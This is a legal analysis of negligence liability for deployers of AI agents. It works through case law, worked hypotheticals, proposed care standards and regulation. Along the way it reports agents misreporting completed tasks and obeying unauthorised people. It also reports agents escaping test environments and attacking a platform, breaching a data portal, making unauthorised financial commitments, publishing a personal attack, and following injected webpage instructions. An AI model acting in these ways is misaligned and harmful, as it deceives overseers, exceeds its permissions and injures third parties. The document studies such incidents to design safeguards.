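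Human review seems to be declining elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that by June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 per cent of their early 2024 rate for changes that used AI, and to 46 per cent for other changes. Some companies reject human review altogether. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

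If this became the custom, a software company could use it as evidence of reasonable care. But in *The T. J. Hooper*, the court reasoned that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a precaution, and a court can use the same reasoning to find that a trade was wrong to abandon one so soon.

### From the act to the delegation

When nobody reviews an agent's actions, any breach must lie in how people set up or supervised the agent. Freshfields reports that, for autonomous acts, the UKJT drafters think much will depend on what the AI can do, how much autonomy it has, and how much supervision it received or should have received.

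The tenant could first object to the letting agency's use of an AI agent to sort emails that might report a gas danger. That is much riskier than booking a plumber for a dripping tap, which is a sensible job for an agent, but the letting agency delegated both tasks because both kinds of request arrived in the same inbox. The tenant could also object to the agent's power to close a request without anyone's confirmation. The letting agency could have limited that power, for instance by keeping any request that mentions a boiler open until a person had read it.

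Monitoring matters because a choice that was reasonable at first can become careless later. If a manager learned in March that the agent was closing genuine requests as duplicates, the organisation would struggle to justify leaving the agent unchanged in April.

These choices deserve more care than any single email because they affect every email. If two days of testing cost £1,000 and the agent handles 30,000 emails a year, the testing costs about three pence an email, far less than paying a clerk to read each one.

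The chance of an error grows with the number of steps in an agent's task, as it does with the number of citations in a brief. If an agent gets each step right 99.5 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, it will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only about 61 per cent of the time.

Monitoring an agent requires more than reading its own reports. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, file storage and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with the agents and trying to make them fail. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when it had not. One agent, which had no tool for deleting emails, disabled its entire email client to protect a secret but did not properly confirm that the secret was gone. The letting agency's manager would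 therefore need to look at some of the closed requests or ring a few tenants.

Delegating a task can be reasonable even if the agent will certainly make some mistakes. Suppose clerks used to overlook one gas warning in 200, and the agent overlooks one in 1,000. Using the agent has made tenants safer, so the poisoned tenant would struggle to show that the decision to use it was careless. Her better argument is that a person should have read the boiler emails as well, because this would have cost little and probably caught her warning.

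An organisation may not know that its staff have delegated work to an agent. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026) believe that people in most organisations already use agents without approval, and argue that directors ought to know about this risk. If a clerk secretly connected an agent to the repairs inbox, the tenant's claim might be easier, because the letting agency would probably be vicariously liable for the clerk's careless choice.

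### Comparisons with people, animals and machines

With so few rulings on AI agents, lawyers will compare them with people and things that courts already know how to deal with.

An AI agent does much the same work as an employee. Vicarious liability does not apply to it, but American courts also hold employers liable for their own carelessness in hiring, training or supervising staff, and an organisation that deploys an agent makes similar choices. However, an employer can learn about a clerk from references and a year's work, while a supplier may replace the model behind an agent overnight. Copies of an agent also share the same weaknesses, so one fault can affect thousands of customers at once. Employers sometimes escape vicarious liability because an employee was acting for private purposes, which an English judge in 1834 called being on "a frolic of his own". That limit makes little sense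 for an agent because it has no private purposes.

A deployer might prefer to compare the agent with an independent contractor. In *Haseldine v Daw* (1941), a landlord hired competent engineers to maintain a lift, and a visitor was hurt when it fell. The Court of Appeal held that the landlord had taken reasonable care by choosing competent engineers, but that the engineers were liable for their careless repair. If an AI agent answers tenants' emails, a tenant harmed by a reply has no contractor to sue. The supplier provided the software but did not undertake to answer the emails, and it may owe the tenant no duty.

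An AI agent is like an animal in that it can behave unpredictably and cannot be sued. In England and Wales, the Animals Act 1971 makes the keeper of a tiger liable for harm it does even if the keeper was careful. A dog's keeper is strictly liable only in narrower circumstances, and only if they knew about the characteristic that made the dog dangerous. The Act does not cover software, and English courts are unlikely to create a similar rule for it without Parliament. Unlike a dog's first bite, which is a warning about that dog, an agent's mistake at one company may be a warning to every company that uses the same model.

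Legally, an agent is closer to a machine. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), a piece of metal flew off a defective tool and injured a worker's eye. The House of Lords held that the employer was not negligent, because it had bought the tool from a reputable supplier and could not have discovered the defect by reasonable inspection. Parliament later made employers liable to their staff for such defects. An agent that closes the wrong email may have no such defect for an expert to find, because the same model can handle thousands of other emails correctly. The deployer has also written the agent's instructions and chosen its powers, so it cannot claim to be merely the buyer.

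The most useful comparison is with entrusting something dangerous to another person. In *Dixon v Bell* (1816), a man sent a young servant to collect his loaded gun and asked for someone to remove the priming powder first. The servant playfully pointed the gun at a child and pulled the trigger. The gun went off, and the child lost an eye. The English court held the owner liable because he should have made the gun safe. American courts apply a similar doctrine, negligent entrustment, for example when an owner lends a car to someone they know is drunk.

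With an AI agent, the dangerous thing is usually the access the deployer gives it, such as a bank login or the power to delete records. Telling the agent to be careful is like removing a gun's priming, while taking away its power to delete is like unloading the gun. The comparison is imperfect because these cases are about entrusting things to people, and most inboxes are less obviously dangerous than a gun. The repairs inbox became dangerous only because of what a tenant might write in it.

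### Whose knowledge counts when a program trades

Fault often depends on what somebody knew, but a program can act by itself without anyone knowing until afterwards. In *Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) had to decide whose knowledge counted when two programs had made a contract.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded. In April 2017 a fault in Quoine's software left the exchange short of normal orders. B2C2's program then used the fallback price its programmer had set, 10 bitcoin for one ether, which was about 250 times the market rate. Quoine's software accepted that price on behalf of other customers. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued because completed orders were irreversible under the exchange's terms.

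Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other party knows it. A court can also set aside a contract if the other party didn't know of the mistake but should have, and behaved unconscionably.

According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the majority asked whether B2C2's programmer knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the program's offer, and whether he had acted to take advantage of that. They considered his knowledge from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. *Algorithmic contracts* explains that the mistake doctrine would also apply to someone who realised later that the other side might be mistaken and let the program keep running to exploit the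 mistake. Quoine lost because B2C2's programmer had not expected such a mistake.

Judge Mance dissented. He would have allowed a court to set aside the contract if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have seen that something had gone fundamentally wrong.

The majority's test could reward inattention, because a trader who never looks at the program may never learn about a mistake. Negligence law is closer to Mance's approach, since it considers what a reasonable deployer should have known. If a reasonable letting agency would have looked at some closed requests, the agency in the example cannot excuse itself by saying that it never looked.

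*Quoine* is also difficult to apply to an AI agent. B2C2's program was deterministic, which Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal Allows Claims Against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) defines as always producing the same output from the same input. A person had chosen the price of 10 bitcoin, so it made sense to ask what he was thinking when he chose it. Nobody chose to close the tenant's email. The model's developer had never heard of the letting agency, and the agency did not know how the model would respond to an email about a yellow flame. A court that looked only for actual knowledge might find that neither company had any.

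The decision concerns contract law and does not bind English or American courts. But automation does not excuse a business from its contracts in England either. In a 2007 case that the Singapore Court of Appeal discussed, an English judge held that insurers had agreed to be bound by policies that software generated automatically, even if they did not yet know about them.

### Unpredictable acts and foreseeable harm

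A deployer may be liable even if nobody could have predicted exactly what its agent did. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell into the hole and caused an explosion, which badly burned an eight-year-old boy. The House of Lords held that burns from the lamps were foreseeable, so it did not matter that nobody could have foreseen the explosion. Blycha and colleagues apply the same principle to agents, arguing that a deployer cannot use an agent's unpredictability to deny that the harm was foreseeable, because the unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk.

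An organisation is liable in negligence for harm caused by its AI agent only if that kind of harm was reasonably foreseeable. In *The Wagon Mound (No 1)* (1961), oil from a ship in Sydney Harbour caught fire and damaged a wharf. The defendant was not liable for the fire because a reasonable person would not have foreseen that the oil could burn on water. Similarly, the fact that agents are unpredictable does not by itself make every kind of harm they cause foreseeable.

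Whether the harm was foreseeable will depend partly on how broadly a court describes it. Almost any harm is foreseeable if the description is as broad as "an agent makes a mistake", but almost none is if it is as narrow as "an agent treats a yellow flame as a duplicate request". Starting with the agent's powers seems more sensible. If an agent can close repair requests, a letting agency can foresee that it might close an urgent one and that a tenant might get hurt as a result. The agency would have a stronger argument that it could not have foreseen the harm if the same agent had broken into a contractor's computers and deleted the contractor's accounts.

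The UKJT considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI system's autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable" (quoted by Pinsent Masons). *Who pays when AI gets it wrong?* (Freshfields and Morgan, 2026) places this statement in the discussion of causation, which concerns whether an autonomous act breaks the link between a defendant's conduct and the harm. The statement does not imply strict liability, because a claimant who relies on negligence still has to prove that the defendant owed a duty and was careless.

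The drafters contrast an AI agent's autonomous acts with misuse by criminals. A knife manufacturer is not generally liable for a stabbing, because the attacker independently decided to commit it. An AI agent's act may also look like an independent decision, but if the law treated it the same way, the victim might have nobody to sue.

### Published incidents as notice

The more people publish about agents' mistakes, the harder it becomes for a deployer to say it did not expect them. Blycha and colleagues argue that published incidents have already put deployers on notice that agents may exceed their instructions and do irreversible things. They conclude that no responsible director could authorise such an agent without a way to limit and revoke its authority. They have an interest in that conclusion because they are proposing a system that does this, but their argument about notice does not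 depend on the system.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn about it until September. In July a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders through a public website. The police treated the tip as spam but objected that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it.

Both agents belonged to the companies that developed the models, so the incidents do not show how often an ordinary business's agent misbehaves. The false tip is probably the more useful warning for the letting agency, because office agents also fill in web forms. The break-in at a health database is more relevant to a company whose agent can run commands or search for security holes.

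*Agents of Chaos* is useful for the same purpose. Shapira and colleagues found that agents sometimes obeyed people who had no authority over them, revealed sensitive information and took destructive actions. The results do not provide an error rate, because the researchers were trying to cause failures and had given the agents very broad access. But the experiment was under way in February 2026, when agents like these were already in wide use. A deployer that gives an agent similar access after that date will find it increasingly hard to claim that these failures were unimaginable.

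A lawsuit may test how much earlier warnings matter. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges that OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly knew that the models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs that they had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

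No court has ruled on these allegations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, and wants court orders and civil penalties. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its models bypassed controls, and said it was strengthening its test environments and monitoring. Even if California wins, the court may not have to decide what reasonable care requires of a business that uses somebody else's agent. As of early December 2026, no court in the United States or England appears to have decided a negligence claim over an agent's unreviewed act.

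### California's AB 316

In California, defendants may not argue that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". Assembly Bill 316 introduced this rule as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026. It applies when a claimant alleges that AI caused them harm and sues someone who developed, modified or used it.

In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this argument. Its only example of an attempt was Air Canada's defence in *Moffatt*, which failed even though no special statute barred it. The law was meant to prevent the argument from gaining acceptance, and the committee noted that claimants would still have to prove every element of their case. If the letting agency were in California, the tenant would still need to show that the agency had been careless.

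The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system worked. Lawmakers amended it in September 2025 to preserve other defences. A defendant can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and about the fault of "any other person or entity".

That wording could affect how much a defendant pays. In California, a defendant who shares the blame for an injury pays only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. If a jury awarded the tenant $100,000 in such damages and found a boiler installer 30 per cent at fault, the letting agency would owe $70,000. The agency presumably could not reduce that further by blaming the AI agent for another 40 per cent, because an AI agent is not a person or a legal entity.

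Courts may have difficulty separating the banned defence from the permitted ones. The letting agency cannot avoid responsibility by saying that the agent did it, but it can still argue that no reasonable letting agency would have expected an agent with these powers to do this. Both arguments rely on the agent having acted unpredictably. To stay within the statute, a defendant will probably have to focus on its own conduct, such as what it tested, what access it gave the agent and what it knew about earlier mistakes.

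## Proposed precautions for organisations that deploy agents

A deployer that cannot blame its agent has to defend its own precautions. Reviewing every action in advance would usually defeat the purpose of having an agent, so a court would have to look instead for limits on what the agent can do, a person's approval for a few important actions, monitoring, and good records. Scholars have started to develop legal standards from these precautions, and some regulators have put them in writing.

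### The Reasonable Agent Standard

In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed Heyneman to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (roughly $31,000). Heyneman could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

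In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) uses this story and three others to argue for a "Reasonable Agent Standard". The standard applies to the people who build an agent rather than to the agent itself, and Yao writes mainly for developers. The standard has four requirements.

| Requirement | What the developer has to provide | Main case behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | The agent describes a high-risk act and waits for approval | The Davos sponsorship |
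| Transparency | The output shows its sources and how uncertain it is | The invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca* |
| Grounding | Checks during a long task that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal | A companion chatbot that drifts into encouraging self-harm |
| Logging | Tamper-evident records of prompts, actions, approvals and permissions | All of them |

An act is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects third parties, involves significant money or has legal consequences. The chatbot case draws on the lawsuits against Character.AI. The remaining case concerns a coding agent whose operator let it find bugs, propose fixes and write a blog. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that the agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The operator had not read the post before it appeared.

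The standard is based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of what people need in order to act together. Two people painting a house have plans that fit together, and each adjusts to what the other does. Yao argues that an agent can imitate this so well that users trust it like a colleague, although it shares no plan with them. Asking for confirmation partly makes up for the lack of a shared plan, because the user has to make the sponsorship part of their own plan before the agent agrees to pay for it.

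After an accident, a court would use the log to work out whether the harmful step was an unauthorised way of pursuing the user's goal or served a new goal. The sponsorship was the first kind, a bad way of getting Heyneman to Davos. Yao compares such cases to hiring an independent contractor, and would look first to the developer or deployer that gave the agent such wide powers. If the agent had switched to a new goal, Yao would make the developer strictly liable, by analogy with an employee on a frolic.

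The contractor analogy suits a consumer like Heyneman better than a company. A company that installs an agent and sets its permissions is both user and deployer, so it cannot claim that somebody else gave the agent its powers. The frolic analogy is even weaker, because an agent has no private purposes.

Most of the standard can nevertheless apply to deployers. Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can already ask for approval before running commands or using the network. Yao argues that these prompts respond to technical risk, but should also appear before an agent spends a large sum or publishes a factual claim about someone. A deployer is often better placed than the developer to fix this, because it knows which actions commit its money or affect its customers. It can also keep logs and make the agent's permissions expire, but it has much less control over how a model reports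 its uncertainty.

Yao considers the standard easy to apply, because a court can check whether a system has these features without judging the quality of its output. But a system can have a confirmation prompt that prevents nothing, so a court would also have to ask how people used the prompt.

### Operational Agency

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a way to organise evidence after something has gone wrong, based on three features of the AI system. The system's goals are evidence of what the people behind it intended, its predictions are evidence of what they could have foreseen, and its safeguards are evidence of how much care they took.

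A graph shows the connections between the people, companies and AI systems involved, with each connection marked as heavy, moderate or light according to how much it mattered. AI systems are never liable, but including them helps a court trace the harm to the person or company that is liable.

In their main example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and it launches other agents that copy protected material. Suppose CreatorBot's log records a high probability of copyright infringement and shows that it continued anyway. The developer's connection to the infringement would be strong if it had prioritised speed over legal compliance and ignored such warnings. The user's connection would be weak, unless the user had told CreatorBot to bypass access restrictions.

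If an agent has flagged forty possible duplicate payments in its log and nobody has read it, the deployer can hardly claim that the forty-first was unforeseeable. The log could also supply estimates of the probability and size of a loss, which courts applying the Hand formula usually lack.

Mukherjee and Chang take the idea too far when they suggest that developers should also answer for risks described in the training data. A large language model has learned from accounts of nearly every kind of accident, so this would make almost any harm foreseeable. The weights on the graph are also matters of judgement, and two experts could easily weight the same connection differently. Mukherjee and Chang accept that a judge or jury would have to decide. They also insist that the framework does not impose strict liability, because nobody is at fault if no reasonable developer could have predicted the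 harm and the safeguards were sound.

A deployer can be at fault even when the system itself is defective. In their case study of ShotSpotter, a system Chicago's police used to listen for gunfire, Mukherjee and Chang blame the supplier for an unreliable design and the city for a policy of relying on it uncritically. Under a settlement announced in August 2025, an alert alone does not justify stopping or searching anyone. A deployer can likewise decide in advance what an agent may do based on a single reading.

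### Three hundred orders overnight

Suppose a purchasing firm in Ohio reorders supplies for 40 dental clinics at the clinics' expense. Its AI agent can spend up to $5,000 on an order without approval. On a normal night it places 20 orders worth $30,000 in total. One night, a software update makes every clinic's stock read zero. By morning the agent has placed 300 orders worth $900,000 in total, each within the $5,000 limit.

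The clinics probably have to honour the orders. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about it. The regular suppliers received 240 of the orders and will take the goods back for a 15 per cent fee, which comes to $108,000. When those suppliers ran out of stock, the agent sent the other 60 orders to suppliers the firm had never used. The new suppliers refuse returns, so the clinics lose another $90,000 reselling the goods at half price. The clinics want the firm to pay the $198,000.

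The $5,000 limit gave almost no protection. It applied to each order but not to the number of orders, so there was no limit on the total the agent could spend. Even without any fault in the data, an agent could get round the limit by splitting a $12,000 purchase into three orders.

The firm could have taken several other precautions. The figures below are assumptions, and each row shows what would have happened if the firm had added only the precaution listed.

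| Added precaution | Cost per year | Loss that night |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $198,000 |
| Cap of $60,000 on each night's total | $2,000 | $9,000 |
| Alert to an employee on call | $18,250 | $27,000 |
| Approval for new suppliers | $540 | $108,000 |
| Holding orders until a clerk checks the list in the morning | $1,875 | Almost nothing |

In this example, the cap delays genuine orders on four busy nights, at a cost of $500 a night. The employee on call earns $50 a night and needs half an hour to respond, by which time the agent has placed about 60 orders. Approving a new supplier takes 20 minutes, and the firm adds 36 a year. The morning check takes ten minutes on each of 250 working days. Both tasks cost $45 an hour.

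Holding the orders until a clerk checks them in the morning is the best value. The clerk does not have to examine each order, because a list of 300 is obviously wrong when there are usually 20. The firm can also cancel the orders without a fee, since they have not gone out. The check would be worth its cost if a night like this were likely to happen more than about once a century, and a firm whose agent depends on 40 clinics' stock records could not reasonably assume that it was rarer.

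The firm would still want a cap for orders that cannot wait, and in case the clerk is careless. But with the cap in place, it does not need an employee on call. That person could save at most the remaining $9,000, so keeping them on call would cost twice as much as it saved even if the agent malfunctioned every year. A court should therefore consider the precautions together, since otherwise a claimant can make almost any missing precaution look cheap by comparing its cost with the whole loss.

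If the firm had a cap, requiring approval for new suppliers would make little difference on this night, but it would protect the clinics from a fraudster who sets up a fake supplier. The firm also needs a reliable way to stop the agent. Cancelling the agent's payment credentials is safer than telling it to stop, because it might misunderstand the instruction. Staff should test this method before they need it. A complete list of order numbers would then let them start cancelling orders immediately.

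Companies already give human buyers budgets and approved suppliers, so the firm could not plausibly argue that such controls were unknown. If the firm had only the $5,000 limit, a court would probably find it careless. The clinics would have a much weaker case if the firm had set a sensible cap and the agent wasted $9,000 before reaching it.

### Prompts that people stop reading

The firm could instead have asked a clerk to approve every order, about 7,300 a year. If only one order in 500 is wrong, the clerk will probably stop reading them properly. Yao concedes that users may get used to confirmation prompts and that too many checkpoints may encourage people to work round them.

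This objection is serious because it applies to the main safeguard in Yao's standard. A company that sends its staff thousands of nearly identical requests has chosen a poor precaution, much like the payroll company whose policy left no time for the checks it required.

Rarer prompts should work better. If the agent asked for approval only when the night's total reached twice the usual amount, the clerk might see five requests a year, and one of them might reveal a real fault. The wording also matters. The clerk has nothing to assess in "Approve order 4471?" but could almost diagnose the problem from "Tonight's total is $60,000 and all 40 clinics report no stock".

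Some deployers will switch the prompts off. Yao would have the log record that decision, and an informed and specific choice could increase the user's share of the blame. It would not excuse a design that lets an agent publish false accusations just because somebody once allowed it to send replies by itself. For an organisation, switching off prompts for small purchases can be reasonable if a hard spending cap remains, since the cap works even when nobody is paying attention.

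### Article 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU has written the most detailed legal duties for deployers, but they do not apply yet. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers of high-risk AI systems must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep the logs they control for at least six months.

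These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were missing. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

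Every deployer in the EU, whatever its system does, already has a lighter duty to take measures to support its staff's AI literacy. The July amendments make clear that deployers need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Ordering dental supplies is unlikely to count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, so Article 26 would probably not apply to the purchasing firm's agent, even in Europe. It would apply to an agent that rejects job applicants. In Germany, a person can sometimes claim damages when someone breaks a statute meant to protect them, but courts have not yet decided whether Article 26 is such a statute. An English or American claimant could use it only as evidence of which precautions are practicable.

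It would be rather general evidence. Article 26 requires a competent person to oversee the system but doesn't specify how often that person must look at it. Six months of logs would also be little help to an English client who sues in the fifth year. The IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, from an association of privacy professionals, gives a better idea of what would persuade a court. Evidence of oversight means a named reviewer, a trigger for intervening, an escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally, rather than an organisational chart. The purchasing firm could provide most of this by naming the clerk and writing down the $60,000 figure. The July amendments also provide for Commission guidelines on Article 26, which may add some detail.

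### NIST and the state defences

American courts have no federal equivalent of Article 26 to draw on. The closest is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in January 2023. It divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. One item calls for a way to switch off a system that departs from its intended use, and for someone responsible for doing so. That would help the clinics argue that a stop mechanism is a normal precaution. The framework sets no spending limits or sample sizes.

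NIST published a companion profile on generative AI in July 2024. In August 2025 it proposed security controls for several uses of AI, including single agents and teams of agents, and in February 2026 it announced an initiative on standards for AI agents. Much of this work concerns security, such as how to verify an agent's identity and what the agent is permitted to access. The work began with concept papers and requests for comment, which give a court little basis for deciding whether a firm that bought an agent took reasonable care.

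Mukherjee and Chang think that a developer's documented adherence to the NIST framework, or to the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, would be powerful but not conclusive evidence of care. They also say it would create a strong presumption of reasonableness, which seems too generous because the NIST framework lets organisations decide how much risk to accept. The purchasing firm could have documented its $5,000 limit, accepted the remaining risk and claimed to follow the framework.

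Some states go further and offer a legal defence to companies that follow a recognised framework. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if it substantially complies with such a framework, including NIST's generative AI profile. But the Act mainly prohibits intentional misuse of AI, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it, so the defence would not help against a negligence claim like the clinics'. Colorado's legislature included a similar defence in its 2024 AI Act, then postponed the Act before it took effect. A company should check the Act's current text before relying on that defence.

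Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence to tort claims, including negligence, that allege poor security caused a data breach. To qualify, a business's cybersecurity programme must conform to a recognised framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework. Extending the defence to AI agents would give deployers certainty and a reason to invest in controls. But if conforming to a framework as flexible as NIST's AI framework were enough, the purchasing firm might win without ever having set a total cap. A legislature that wants to offer this defence would do better to name the controls it requires.

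### Making deployers pay regardless of fault

A rival view is that courts should hold deployers strictly liable instead of judging how careful they were. The purchasing firm would then pay for its agent's wrong orders however careful it had been. Because the firm would bear both the losses and the cost of preventing them, it could work out the best cap itself, and no judge would have to decide whether the cap should have been $60,000 or $100,000. Victims could be compensated without having to prove carelessness.

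Yao cites the law professor David Vladeck, who argued in 2014 that strict liability may be the only stable way to allocate losses from advanced AI. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes strict criminal liability for people whose agents commit crimes through commonly known risks. Krook worries about agents that hire people online to carry out parts of a crime unknowingly. Vladeck's proposal concerns compensating victims and Krook's concerns punishing users, but both respond to the difficulty of finding a guilty or careless mind behind an agent's act.

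The EU has considered strict liability for deployers. In 2020 the European Parliament called for operators of high-risk AI to pay regardless of fault, up to €2 million for death or injury, and to carry insurance. In 2022 the European Commission instead proposed a fault-based directive, which it withdrew in 2025. The new Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability on producers, but not on ordinary deployers.

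Strict liability also gives firms a reason to stop using agents that do more harm than good. Suppose the purchasing agent saves the firm $5,000 a year compared with human clerks, but even with every sensible precaution, its mistakes cost the clinics $9,000 a year more than the clerks' did. Under negligence law, a careful firm can keep the saving and leave the clinics with the loss. Under strict liability, it would have to pay the clinics for their losses, so it would switch the agent off.

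Critics reply that strict liability can also discourage useful systems. The hospital tool described earlier misses 10 cancers in every 100, where radiologists miss 20. If only five of the radiologists' misses are careless, the hospital pays damages for five without the tool but for ten if it is strictly liable for the tool, even though the tool finds ten more cancers. The hospital would therefore save money by using the less accurate method. Making it strictly liable for its radiologists as well would remove this distortion, but would transform medical negligence law for reasons that have little to do with AI.

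The deployer is also not always best able to prevent the harm. The purchasing firm can set a cap far more easily than the developer. But if a supplier's web page contains hidden text telling the agent to order 500 boxes of gloves, the developer may be better placed to train the model to ignore it. Making only the deployer pay would give the developer less reason to do so, especially where its contract limits its liability. Large companies might put pressure on developers by switching to safer models, but a firm that serves 40 clinics has few ways of testing which model is safer.

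Insurance could spread the cost of harm, and Yao suggests lower premiums for systems with the safeguards in the Reasonable Agent Standard. If premiums didn't depend on safeguards, an insured deployer might take less care. Compulsory insurance would be hard to introduce while some insurers are excluding AI risks.

The case for strict liability seems strongest when an agent harms a stranger. The clinics chose their purchasing firm and could have insisted on a contract that made the firm pay for the agent's mistakes. The software maintainer whom an agent attacked online had no such opportunity, and neither did anyone else the agent might have written about.

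Even for strangers, a less drastic change would deal with part of the problem, which is that care is often hard to judge when the deployer controls record-keeping and has not kept adequate records. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against whoever controlled a missing or inadequate log, or make that party prove that it was not at fault. A deployer with good records could still defend itself, but one without them would be close to liable regardless of fault.
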